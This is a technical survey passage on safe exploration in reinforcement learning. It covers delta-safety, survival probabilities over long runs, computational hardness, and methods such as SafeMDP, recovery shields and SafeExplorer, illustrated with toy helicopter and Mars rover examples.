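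At each state, Fisac and colleagues describe the unknown disturbance by a normal distribution and take as its bound the interval that contains it with a chosen probability p. With a single disturbance, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean for p = 0.95, 4.89 for p = 0.999999, and infinitely far for p = 1. They warn that a p close to 1 may leave the machine with a small or even empty safe region. A designer who insists on certainty here reaches the same result as Moldovan and Abbeel, that the agent must not start.

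### Leaving rare failures out of the model

A designer can also satisfy the third premise by treating rare failures as impossible. In the toy helicopter example, this means setting ε to zero and deleting the crashed state. The remaining MDP has only the ground and air states. The agent can always move between them and may practise without limit.

Let F be the event that one of the omitted failures occurs during the run. If the model is otherwise correct, the agent can get home whenever F does not occur, so the real probability of return is at least 1 − P(F). The designer has therefore accepted a probability below one without stating it. If the true crash risk is 0.001 per practice step, an agent that is certain to return under the model after 1,000 practice steps actually returns with probability about 0.37.

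The omission also affects planning, because ten practice steps and 10,000 are equally safe in the agent's model, so it has no reason to stop at ten. An agent whose model includes the 0.1% risk can weigh what it expects to learn from another practice step against the chance of losing the helicopter. An agent that omits the risk assigns crashes zero probability, so no observation can correct the mistake.

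Every model omits some possible failures. Models of a helicopter, for example, rarely include meteorite strikes. A requirement to return with 99% probability is therefore also only as reliable as the model, but it lets the designer include known failures and still allow the agent to fly.

### Where certainty is possible

The first premise is false in a simple enough world. The 2011 workshop paper uses the grid of heights described earlier, where the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Permitted moves always succeed, the heights never change, and the agent sees the exact heights of the eight squares around it.

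Moldovan and Abbeel set the required probability of taking only reversible moves to 1. The agent may move to a square only if the heights it has already seen guarantee a way back. Suppose it stands at height 3 next to a square at height 1. It could step down but not climb straight back, so it may step down only if it has already seen another route back up, such as one through a neighbouring square at height 2. Otherwise, it looks at other parts of the grid first and may step down later if it finds a way back.

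With this rule, the agent never leaves its connected component, the set of squares it can travel between in both directions. In the examples shown, it explored the whole component. An R-MAX explorer with the same exploration bonus got trapped in one grid and took two irreversible steps in another. Certainty is possible here because the agent is uncertain only about squares it hasn't seen, and it can resolve that uncertainty by looking. On the simulated Martian terrain of the 2012 paper, where the agent has only noisy height measurements, it could no longer explore with certainty.

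Even in the grid, the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent covers its whole component. Suppose a ring-shaped corridor has six squares with heights 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the agent starts on the first square and sees only the two next to it. It could walk all the way round by dropping to 1, climbing one level at a time to 5, and dropping back to 3. But it can't see the other three squares before the first drop, so it never moves. If all heights are equally likely, only one of the 125 combinations for those squares would let it return. Staying put is therefore reasonable, but the agent misses the rest of a corridor that it could have explored safely.

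In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues guarantee safety with certainty for an agent that cannot see the results of its actions in advance. They assume that every action has a fixed outcome, that the agent starts in a region it knows how to get around, that similar actions in similar states have similar results, and that the agent knows a limit on how much those results can differ. For example, suppose the outcomes of an action can be at most twice as far apart as the points where the agent takes it. If the agent has tried the action at one point and repeats it 0.1 metres away, the new result is within 0.2 metres of the old one. The action is safe if the agent can recover from everywhere within 0.2 metres of the old result.

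Bıyık and colleagues point out that without such an assumption the agent could not take even its first action. They consider the assumption mild and note that if the agent overestimates the limit, the guarantee still holds but exploration is less efficient. If the agent underestimates the limit, however, it may judge a dangerous action safe. The method also treats every outcome as fixed, which excludes chance failures, and they tested it on simulated navigation tasks.

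### How small risks add up

Most physical machines can fail by chance, and a risk that seems negligible on one step can make failure almost certain over many. With ε = 0.001, the toy helicopter survives 1,000 practice steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 10,000 steps with probability about 0.00005.

If the risk changes over time, whether the helicopter can survive for ever depends on the sum of the risks. Let rₖ be the probability that it crashes at step k, given that it has survived until then, and suppose that every rₖ is below one. The probability of surviving n steps is

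(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ).

As n grows, this product approaches the probability of surviving forever, which is positive exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

To prove that a positive probability requires a finite sum, note that 1 − x is never greater than e⁻ˣ. The product is therefore at most

e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit.

Conversely, suppose the sum is finite. Then after some step m, the remaining risks add up to at most ½. The probability of crashing after step m is at most the sum of those risks, so a helicopter that has survived m steps survives forever with probability at least ½. The probability of surviving the first m steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Multiplying the two gives a positive probability of surviving forever.

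The table shows three ways in which a risk that starts at 0.001 might develop.

| Risk at step k | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps | Survives 1 million steps | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| 0.001/k | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0 |
| 0.001/k² | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

If the helicopter's risk of crashing at step k is 0.001/k, it will eventually crash with probability one, because the risks go to zero but have an infinite sum. The asymptotically optimal agents studied by Cohen, Catt and Hutter can crash with probability one for the same reason, even if they explore less and less often. But surviving for ever may be the wrong requirement, since this helicopter has a 98.6% chance of lasting a million steps.

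The sum can be finite if the danger depends on a fixed fact that the agent does not know. Suppose the agent believes with 90% probability that practising is harmless, and with 10% probability that it carries a 1% crash risk per step. The risk on the first step is 0.1%, the same as with ε = 0.001. But each safe step is evidence that practising is harmless, and after 500 of them the risk on the next step is about 0.0007%. The helicopter survives for ever with 90% probability, compared with zero when the risk stays at 0.1%.

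*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) offers a guarantee for this kind of uncertainty. Each state has a fixed safety value that the agent has to estimate. With a chosen probability, the error bounds on all its estimates are correct at all times, which makes every state it enters safe. The guarantee needs no time limit because the agent risks wrong error bounds only once, not at every step.

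A chance failure that can recur at any step is different, even if the disturbances are bounded. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) simulates a rimless wheel, a set of spokes that rolls downhill, as a very simple model of walking. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, the wheel rolls forever. When the slope instead varied randomly from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees and never more than 10 degrees from the average, the wheel stopped after about 643,600 steps on average, because an unlucky series of shallow slopes can slow it to a halt. At that rate, it has about a 99.8% chance of lasting 1,000 steps and a 21% chance of lasting a million.

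*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a general result about such cases. It applies to systems whose next state depends continuously on the current state and a random disturbance, which is drawn afresh at each step from a known, closed and bounded set. The safe region must also be closed and bounded. Such a system has a positive probability of staying safe for ever from some starting state only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. So unless the system is certain to stay safe from some starting state, its probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state.

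A simpler argument gives the same result when there are finitely many states. If no such set exists, then from every safe state some sequence of possible disturbances leads out of the safe region. Like the agent that moves at random in a communicating MDP, the system keeps getting new chances to leave, so it eventually leaves with probability one.

An agent can take some risks and still survive for ever with high probability, provided that it eventually reaches a place of certain safety. Wu and colleagues use this to certify systems by first finding a robust invariant set, then checking that the system has a high enough probability of reaching it within a limited time without leaving the safe region. In the toy helicopter example, the ground is certainly safe for an agent that waits. With ε = 0.001, an agent that practises ten times, then lands and stays down, survives for ever with a probability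 of 0.99.

An agent that is to keep practising at a constant risk has no such refuge, so lowering the required probability from one does not help if the requirement covers an unlimited time. Practising for ever has a survival probability of zero, which fails a requirement of 1% as surely as one of 100%. The requirement must also state how long the machine has to survive. Teuwen and colleagues use a formula that connects the two. If the total risk over N steps may be at most R, it is enough to keep the risk at each step at or below

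1 − (1 − R)^(1/N).

The table applies this to a run of 10,000 steps and shows how many practice steps the toy helicopter may take if ε = 0.001.

| Required probability of survival | Practice steps allowed at ε = 0.001 | Constant risk per step allowed over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 10 | about 1 in 995,000 |
| 95% | 51 | about 1 in 195,000 |
| 50% | 692 | about 1 in 14,400 |

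## Requiring return with a chosen probability instead

A requirement to get home with 99% probability, say, is incomplete until it states from where and at what moment. Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that somebody recalls the agent at a random time. The agent starts in a home state s₀ and follows an exploration policy πₒ until the recall time T. It then switches to a return policy πᵣ, which tries to bring it back to s₀. They call πₒ δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

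E_β E^P_(s₀, πₒ) [ E^P_(S_T, πᵣ) [B_s₀] ] ≥ δ.

S_T is the agent's state at recall, and B_s₀ is 1 if the agent reaches home from there and 0 otherwise. The innermost expectation is therefore the probability of getting home from S_T in one particular MDP. The middle expectation averages this probability over the states the agent might be in at recall, and E_β averages over the MDPs in the belief. The user chooses δ, the safety level.

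Ergodicity requires that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, while δ-safety requires only a likely way home from wherever the policy is likely to leave the agent. States that the agent can never enter, like the wall with a hole in Breakout, therefore no longer matter. If the belief is ergodic and there are finitely many states, every policy is δ-safe even for δ = 1, because the agent can get home by acting at random. So δ-safety restricts the agent only where there may be traps.

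For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes with the same probability, 1 − γ, at every step, though their method also works with a fixed time. With γ = 0.99, the agent has 99 steps on average. Take the air as home in the toy helicopter example, and let the agent practise until recall. The recall comes after exactly t steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and the helicopter is then intact with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding up over all t gives a probability of

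(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For γ = 0.99, an agent that practises until recall returns with probability 0.50 if the crash risk ε is 0.01, 0.91 if ε is 0.001, and 0.99 if ε is 0.0001. With a required safety level of 0.95 and ε = 0.001, the agent therefore cannot practise until recall, but it can practise 73 times, then land and wait.

The safety level is an average over both the MDPs that the agent considers possible and the times at which it may be recalled. A 0.9-safe policy may carry a 10% risk in every MDP, or it may be harmless in most MDPs and fatal in a group with a total probability of 10% under the agent's belief. Because it averages over recall times, the formula is weaker than Moldovan and Abbeel's informal description, in which the agent could get back if stopped "at any time". With γ = 0.99, a policy that flies safely for 230 steps and then always crashes is still 0.9-safe, because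 the probability of recall before the crash is just over 90%.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

The formula is complicated, and Moldovan and Abbeel defend it with counterexamples to three definitions that may seem more natural.

The simplest alternative is a list that marks each state and action as safe or unsafe. In one counterexample, two policies leave home by the same action and pass through the same state, B. Under one policy, the agent can get home with probability 0.8, while the other always ends in a state that it can't leave. So neither B nor the action that leads there is safe or unsafe in itself. The toy helicopter example shows the same problem with a single action, practising. With ε = 0.01, practising once and then landing ends well 99% of the time, but practising forever always ends in a crash. A list has to allow both plans or forbid both, because it can't specify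 how often the agent may take the risk.

Lists of safe states or actions do work when safety must be certain, because an action with no risk remains risk-free however often it is repeated. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) define a safe set as the state-action pairs from which the agent can return to a region it knows to be safe, with probability one and without doing anything dangerous. Moldovan and Abbeel themselves recommended a list for helicopters in their 2011 workshop paper, because experienced pilots can name the ranges of tilt, position and speed within which the helicopter would land safely with its controls shut down. Their 2012 framework can also limit the probability of leaving such a set.

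Requiring only that a way home exist in each MDP is not enough, because the agent may not know which way to take. Suppose the agent goes from S to B in one of two equally likely MDPs, and the way back leads through state U in one and state L in the other. If the agent doesn't know which MDP it is in and a wrong turn is final, it gets home only half the time, even though a way back always exists. The formula correctly gives 0.5 because it uses the same return policy in both MDPs.

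This ignorance is harmless if the agent can find out the way before committing itself. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives an example with three possible environments, each with a different correct final move. The agent can first ask two questions, whose answers together identify the environment. A single policy then reaches the target with probability one in all three, because its last move depends on the answers.

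Another reason not to demand certainty is that sometimes the agent can only become nearly certain of the way back. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate the difference with two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a pack of 52, and the player has to name it. They may look at a random card and shuffle it back in as often as they like before answering. It takes about 230 looks on average to see all the other cards, after which the player can answer with certainty. In the second game, the pack contains an extra copy of one card, and the player has to name that card. They can count which card comes up most often, but the count could still be misleading by chance however many times they look, so no strategy wins with probability one.

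A standard bound (not from that paper) shows that 2,650 looks are enough to win the second game with 99% probability, and that about 710 more cut the remaining risk by a factor of ten. If an agent's way home depended on such a guess, requiring certainty would keep it at home, but it could meet any δ below 1 by looking long enough.

The last alternative is to check safety in the mean MDP. In that MDP, each attempt to return has a new chance of success, even if in reality one failure means all later attempts fail too. A return that is unlikely under the belief can therefore look certain, as with the wreck that is probably permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample with two equally likely MDPs and a policy that is unsafe under the belief but safe in the mean MDP.

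### Why exact safety is hard to compute

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that working with the exact definition is NP-hard. Their proof turns a standard problem in logic, 3SAT, into a journey home. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "u or v or not w", each with three terms, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. They construct an MDP and a belief from such a formula:

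1. The agent's home is a state D, from which it can go to a state S. The way back from S passes through all the clauses in turn, and in each clause the agent has to go through the state for one of the three terms.
2. The agent can leave a term's state only if that term is true.
3. The belief gives equal weight to every assignment of true and false to the variables, and the agent does not know which one is real.
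4. The exploration policy to be checked is to go from D to S and stay there until recall.

For the formula "(u or v or not w) and (not u or v or w)", a return policy that goes through v in both clauses gets home whenever v is true, which is half the time. In general, if some assignment makes every clause true, the agent can choose its route to suit that assignment. With m variables, that assignment is the real one with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the agent gets home with at least that probability. If there is no such assignment, every route is blocked in every MDP. A fast way to tell whether the policy is δ-safe for a small enough δ would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3SAT.

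The proof does not establish the theorem as stated, which concerns whether any δ-safe policy exists. In this construction one always does, because the agent may stay at home. The proof shows only that checking a given policy is hard, and only at a tiny safety level. With 30 variables, 2⁻ᵐ is about one in a billion.

A small change, which is not in the paper, extends the result to useful safety levels. It gives a weight of 0.9 to an MDP in which the agent can leave every state, and shares the remaining 0.1 among the original MDPs. The best chance of getting home is then 0.9 if the formula cannot be satisfied, and at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 2⁻ᵐ if it can. Checking exactly whether the chance can reach this higher value is therefore just as hard. But with 30 variables, the two values differ by only about one in ten billion, so the argument does not rule out a fast method that gives a good estimate.

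Results on related problems suggest that the difficulty is real. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) look for the single policy with the highest average return over a distribution of MDPs. This problem is close to Moldovan and Abbeel's and is also NP-hard. Chatterjee and colleagues consider policies that must succeed with a given probability in every possible MDP, instead of on average. They report that this problem is NP-hard even with only two MDPs and no cycles, and even if the method may give either answer in cases close to the threshold.

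Requiring probability one does not make the computation easier in general. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a single policy reaches a target with probability one in every MDP on a list. The problem is therefore among the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and at least as hard as 3SAT. The policy may also need memory exponential in the number of MDPs, because it has to track which ones it has ruled out.

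The problem is difficult because the transition probabilities are uncertain. Moldovan and Abbeel note in the workshop paper that if these probabilities are known, the best safe exploration policy can be found by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Their approximation therefore plans as if the mean probabilities were the true ones and subtracts a penalty for the error.

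### A penalty for uncertain transitions

Let p(s′ | s, a) be the mean of the unknown probability P(s′ | s, a) under the belief. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

For each possible next state, this measures how far the true probability falls below its mean, averaged over the belief, with any excess above the mean counting as zero. If the agent knows the probabilities, σ is zero, and otherwise it is negative. (In the conference version, Moldovan and Abbeel print max where the full version has min, which would turn the penalty into a bonus of the same size.)

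Their Theorem 2 applies when the total reward in every MDP in the belief lies between 0 and 1, as a probability of getting home does. For any policy, the expected total reward in the mean MDP, with σ added at each step as a penalty, is then at most the true average over the belief. The policy is therefore δ-safe if this penalised reward is at least δ.

To see why, let V(s′) be the agent's chance of getting home from s′ in a given MDP. The agent's chance of getting home after an action depends on the average of P × V over the belief, but the mean MDP uses the average of P times the average of V. The difference is the average of (P − p) × V, summed over next states s′, where p is the average of P. It is negative if, for example, the agent is likely to stay at the bottom of a slope in exactly those MDPs where it can never climb out.

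This difference is hard to calculate exactly because V depends on the policy and on the MDP. But V always lies between 0 and 1, so (P − p) × V is at least 0 where P exceeds p, and at least P − p where P is below p. Averaging these worst cases gives σ, which never understates the loss and does not depend on the policy.

Now suppose a rover is at the bottom of a slope, with home at the top. Either it can always climb the slope, which has a probability of 0.8, or it never can. The penalty for trying is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. An attempt in the mean MDP succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the rover where it was, so the penalised chance v of getting home satisfies

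v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the calculation doubles the risk from 0.2 to 0.4. Half of the penalty is for MDPs in which the climb is less likely than average to succeed, and half for those in which the rover is less likely than average to stay at the bottom. The exact correction is only half as large, because staying at the bottom is no loss worth protecting against. If the slope is passable with a probability of 0.5 or less, the formula gives zero or a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

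The table compares this case with two versions of the toy helicopter that practises until recall, with γ = 0.99. In one, the agent knows that the crash risk is 0.1% per step. In the other, it believes there is a 90% chance that practising is harmless and a 10% chance that it carries a 1% crash risk per step, which gives the same average risk.

| Case | True probability of getting home | In the mean MDP | In the mean MDP with the penalty |
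|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter, known risk | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Helicopter, uncertain risk | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.748 |
| Slope, passable with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The mean MDP can overestimate or underestimate the probability of return, while the penalised figure never overestimates it. The penalised figure is exact when the risk is known, because σ penalises only uncertainty about the probabilities. In the second row it gives a risk of about 25% instead of 5%, so it can overstate the risk by much more than a factor of two. An agent with a safety level of 0.95 would reject this plan even though the plan just meets that level.

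### Two planning problems in place of one

With the penalty, both halves of the safety requirement become ordinary sums of rewards. For the journey home, the agent gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches s₀, and the run then ends. For the exploration phase, a recall with probability 1 − γ per step has the same effect as discounting future rewards by γ. Moldovan and Abbeel can therefore solve the problem in two steps:

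1. Find the return policy that gives the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state s, and call this chance v(s).
2. Find the exploration policy with the highest expected reward, including a bonus for visiting little-known parts of the environment, among those for which the expected sum of γᵗ((1 − γ)v(S_t) + γσ(S_t, A_t)) over all steps t is at least δ.

The first step is a standard planning problem, and it can be solved first because the best way home from a given state does not depend on how the agent got there. The second step is a planning problem with one constraint, which is again a linear program. Any exploration method that adds a bonus to the reward, as R-MAX does, can be used here. Users can add further constraints, such as a minimum expected reward. The workshop paper gives the example of a chemical plant that experiments with its process but must still cover its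 costs.

Algorithm 1 in the paper repeats both steps after every move. The agent updates its belief with what it has just seen, recalculates the bonus and the penalty, makes a new plan, and carries out only the first action. Under the plan from the second step, the agent would often choose at random among several actions, and in the experiments this sometimes led to aimless wandering. The agent therefore takes the safest of those actions. This keeps the plan within its safety level, since the safest action is at least as safe as the random mixture.

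### Safer agents that explored more

The first experiments use the same kind of height grid as the workshop paper. The bonus for a move is proportional to the number of unseen squares it would reveal. Moldovan and Abbeel generated random grids from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares and blocked a varying share of the squares with walls. They ran 1,000 trials at the smallest size and 20 at the largest.

They compared their method with three others: the same bonus without the safety constraint, the original R-MAX, and a near-Bayesian method by Kolter and Ng. The last two behave identically here, because a single visit to a square reveals all the moves out of it. The safe agent uncovered a larger share of the map, because the others tended to drop into places they could not leave.

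In one grid, a move east is safe with probability 0.8, since only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. At δ = 1 the agent does not make the move, although the bonuses beyond it are much higher. It makes the move only when δ is 0.6 or below, because the penalised calculation doubles the risk from 0.2 to 0.4, as with the rover's slope. At δ = 0.7 the agent therefore refuses the move, even though it meets the safety requirement.

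The second experiment simulates a rover like the Mars Science Laboratory on real Martian terrain. Moldovan and Abbeel divide the 2 km by 1 km area into 5,000 squares of 20 by 20 metres. The rover can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb only 5 degrees without slipping. Between neighbouring squares, it can descend 20 metres but climb only about 1.75 metres, so it may be unable to get out of any crater it enters. Its initial map comes from satellite images and is accurate to about a quarter of a metre. The rover can also measure heights from a distance, with a typical error of about a millimetre per metre of distance.

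The table shows the results after 15,000 steps. The measure of success is the fall in the entropy of the height map, or how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

| Method | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| Safe exploration, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| Safety checked in the mean MDP, δ = 0.98 | as poor as without safety | 2.55 s |
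| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious safe rover learned more than twice as much. Among the safe rovers, a lower safety level led to more exploration. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible because the belief describes each height by a normal distribution, so after any number of measurements there is still some probability that a slope is too steep to climb.

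The fourth row shows that the counterexample about mean probabilities matters in practice. In the mean MDP, each attempt at a doubtful slope has an independent chance of success. A rover that checks its safety there calculates that it can get up any slope that might be passable if it tries often enough, so a nominal safety level of 0.98 gives it no protection.

These results come from one patch of terrain, with a single number for each setting. They measure how much the rover learned but not how often it could have returned home, so they do not test whether it achieved the chosen safety level.

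The safety constraint made planning about three to seven times slower. At δ = 0.98, planning 15,000 steps takes about 24 hours, or roughly six seconds per step, compared with just under 7 hours without the constraint. This hardly matters for a Mars rover. Moldovan and Abbeel give a communication delay of 16.6 minutes, in which the rover could travel about 20 metres, or one square. A helicopter controller that has to send a command every tenth of a second could not wait that long. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) object that solving a large linear program at every step is computationally demanding even for small state spaces. They propose a method for deterministic environments that needs less computation.

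Roderick and colleagues point out that the method also assumes the agent already knows how the visible features of a state determine what its actions will do. The Mars rover is uncertain about heights, but it assumes it can climb any slope of up to 5 degrees. Neither the belief nor the penalty accounts for the possibility of getting stuck in loose sand on a gentle slope.

### A safety level for each plan

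The definition of δ-safety refers to a fixed home state, but Moldovan and Abbeel's Algorithm 1 sets s₀ to the agent's current state at the start of every round. Each plan therefore has to allow a return to the state where the agent made it, which may be far from where the agent first started.

At δ = 1 this makes no difference, because an agent that can certainly undo each move can retrace its whole journey. Below 1, the risk of being unable to return grows with each move. If the agent can undo each of 100 moves with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it can get back to the start with probability 0.37.

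Moving the home state after a crash makes the crashed state the new home. The agent is already there, so every policy is δ-safe for any δ. Like regret measured from the agent's present state, the safety requirement then no longer reflects the crash.

Keeping the original home would not be enough to make δ a guarantee for the whole run, because the agent could still take the full permitted risk with each new plan. Suppose the toy helicopter has a crash risk of 0.0001 per practice step, with γ = 0.99 and a required safety level of 0.98. A plan to practise until recalled is 0.99-safe, so the agent may follow it. If nobody recalls the helicopter, the agent makes the same plan after every step, and each plan meets the required safety level. After 15,000 steps, the probability that the helicopter is intact is only 0.22.

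The Mars experiment has a similar mismatch. With γ = 0.999, recall comes after 999 steps on average in each plan, but the run lasts about 15 times as long. A machine with a constant risk per step that barely meets a safety level of 0.98 under this recall assumption would survive 15,000 steps with a probability of about 0.74. That probability falls to 0.19 at a safety level of 0.90 and to about 0.002 at 0.70. The rover would probably do better, since most of its risk comes from uncertainty about fixed heights, which it can reduce by looking.

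δ therefore limits the risk of each plan and not that of the run. Turchetta and colleagues accordingly describe the method as giving probabilistic guarantees "at every time step". Roderick and colleagues warn against confusing such guarantees with safety over a whole run. In their view, an agent that is safe only with high probability at each step will, if it runs for long enough, take a dangerous action with probability one. That is true if the risk per step stays above some fixed level, though not if the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

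One way to extend the guarantee to the run comes from control engineering. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a machine that must stay safe for a mission of fixed length with at least a chosen probability, and makes a new plan at every step. After each step, they calculate how likely the old plan would be to keep the machine safe for the rest of the mission, given its present state. The new plan must be at least as likely to keep it safe. They prove that the whole mission then keeps the safety level of the first plan.

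Suppose the toy helicopter has a 0.01 probability of crashing at each practice step and must survive the whole mission with probability at least 0.90. The agent can plan to practise ten times and then land, which is safe with probability 0.904. After five safe steps, the rest of this plan is safe with probability 0.951. Under Wang and Gros's rule, a new plan must be at least as safe as that, so it can contain at most five more practice steps. An agent that applied the 0.90 requirement afresh to each new plan could plan another ten steps, and then another ten after those. If it kept doing this, it would survive a hundred practice steps with probability 0.37.

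The rule also avoids a problem with demanding the same safety level at every step. Bad luck may leave the machine in a state from which no plan reaches that level, and a fixed requirement would then rule out every option. The rule always allows the old plan. Algorithm 1 solves the same problem by moving home to the current state, provided that the agent can stay there, but this loses the guarantee for the run. Wang and Gros assume that the machine's probabilities are known, but the averaging argument behind their proof also holds for a belief that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. In principle, a version of Algorithm 1 could therefore keep its original home and carry forward the remaining safety.

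## What other methods assume in place of ergodicity

An agent that plans with δ-safety relies on its belief about the environment, so its safety level is unreliable if that belief is badly wrong. Other methods that give up ergodicity also need some knowledge to replace it, because an agent that starts with none can't reliably solve the Heaven or Hell problem. Designers have given agents a region they know how to return to, a mentor they can ask, or a harmless way of doing nothing.

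### Staying where return is known

In SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, each action has a fixed outcome that the agent knows. The agent does not know the safety value of each state, which must stay above a threshold, but it can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits.

The agent starts in a small set of states that are known to be safe and that it can move between. This set can be a single state if the agent can stay there. The safety value must also change by at most L per unit of distance between states. Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 0.5 per metre, and measurements show that the value at the agent's position is at least 1.2. Every state within 2.4 metres is then safe, and the agent can infer this without visiting those states.

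The agent must also be able to reach a state in one step from those it already permits itself, and to return to them through states it has classed as safe. It adds the states that pass these tests to the permitted set. Among the permitted states where a measurement might enlarge the set, it then picks the one with the most uncertain value, goes there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and repeats the process.

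Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After finitely many measurements, it has found the whole region it can safely explore, up to a chosen accuracy. δ-safety offers neither guarantee. SafeMDP can guarantee safety for the whole run because the safety values are fixed.

SafeMDP was tested on a simulated 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian terrain, divided into 1 metre squares. The patch includes a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version that checked slopes, but not whether the rover could get back, soon got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored slopes. It crossed the crater's edge and eventually tried an unsafe move. Its check had no effect because the transition model treats Mars as flat, with every square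 reachable from every other. The modelled MDP is therefore communicating, and only the safety values represent the danger.

In this test, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower error bounds than their theorem requires, aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the smoothness settings to get both safety and useful exploration. If the real terrain is rougher than those settings imply, the theorem does not apply.

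SafeMDP also takes measurements in parts of the safe region that the agent's task may never need. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces a successor, GoOSE, which lets an ordinary learning algorithm with no safety checks suggest where to go next. The agent goes there if it knows the place is safe. Otherwise it takes measurements inside the safe region until it can either approve the suggestion or rule it out. In the paper's experiments, GoOSE needed significantly less data than earlier methods, but it still assumes a safe start and a smooth safety function.

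Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter's method of analogies assumes that the designer can provide a rule that matches an action in one state with an action in a similar state, and a limit on how much the probabilities of their results can differ. The agent therefore does not need to know in advance where its actions lead. If it has driven over one sandy square, it can predict what will happen on another before entering it. But it may add an action to those it considers safe only if it can return afterwards with probability one, so the method rules out any manoeuvre with a small, permanent chance of breaking the machine.

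### A backup controller that brings the machine back

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, requires recovery only with high probability. A shield is a program that checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. In Goodall's method, the designer provides a simple backup controller and a robust invariant set in which it can keep the machine. The agent may leave this set as long as the backup controller can probably bring it back:

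1. The agent proposes an action.
2. From a model learned during the run, the shield predicts where the machine will go if it takes this action and the backup controller then runs for N steps. For each step, it calculates a region that should contain the machine with probability 1 − εₜ.
3. If all of these regions are within the safety limits and the last one is inside the invariant set, the agent carries out its action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

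If the machine starts in the invariant set and the permitted risks εₜ add up to ε, it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, with a permitted risk of 0.0001 per step, it stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least 90%. The guarantee can also cover an unlimited run if the permitted risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine, which the agent does not have at first. Early in training, the shielded agent broke the safety limits. By the end, it stayed within them in all ten simulated tasks, and in seven it had the highest or joint-highest reward among the methods that also stayed within the limits.

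One of those seven was a one-legged hopping robot. The shield overrode the agent at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and collected the full reward for doing so. Goodall attributes the constant overrides to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of the region in which it provably works.

The designer also needs to know a lot about the machine in advance. The hopping robot's backup controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's equations, and nobody has those equations for a real robot. The method is therefore best suited to improving the performance of a machine that the designer can already keep stable.

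### Recovery that sometimes fails

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated walking robots, with a separate recovery policy that takes over whenever a robot's height or tilt is too far from its normal upright pose. It trains the recovery policy beforehand and then keeps it fixed, without requiring any proof that recovery works. The region in which the agent keeps control grows during training.

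These interventions distort learning if the algorithm treats the recovery policy's actions as the agent's own, because standard algorithms such as PPO adjust a policy according to how well its actions turned out. SafeExplorer leaves the recovery policy's steps out of the policy update but still includes their consequences when it evaluates the agent's earlier actions. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this removes the bias. The agent also learns to imitate the recovery policy, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

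The table compares SafeExplorer with PPO without recovery, averaged over ten training runs. The last column also counts falls during the recovery policy's training.

| Robot | Recoveries that succeed | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97 to 100% | 3,899 | 15 | 21-fold |
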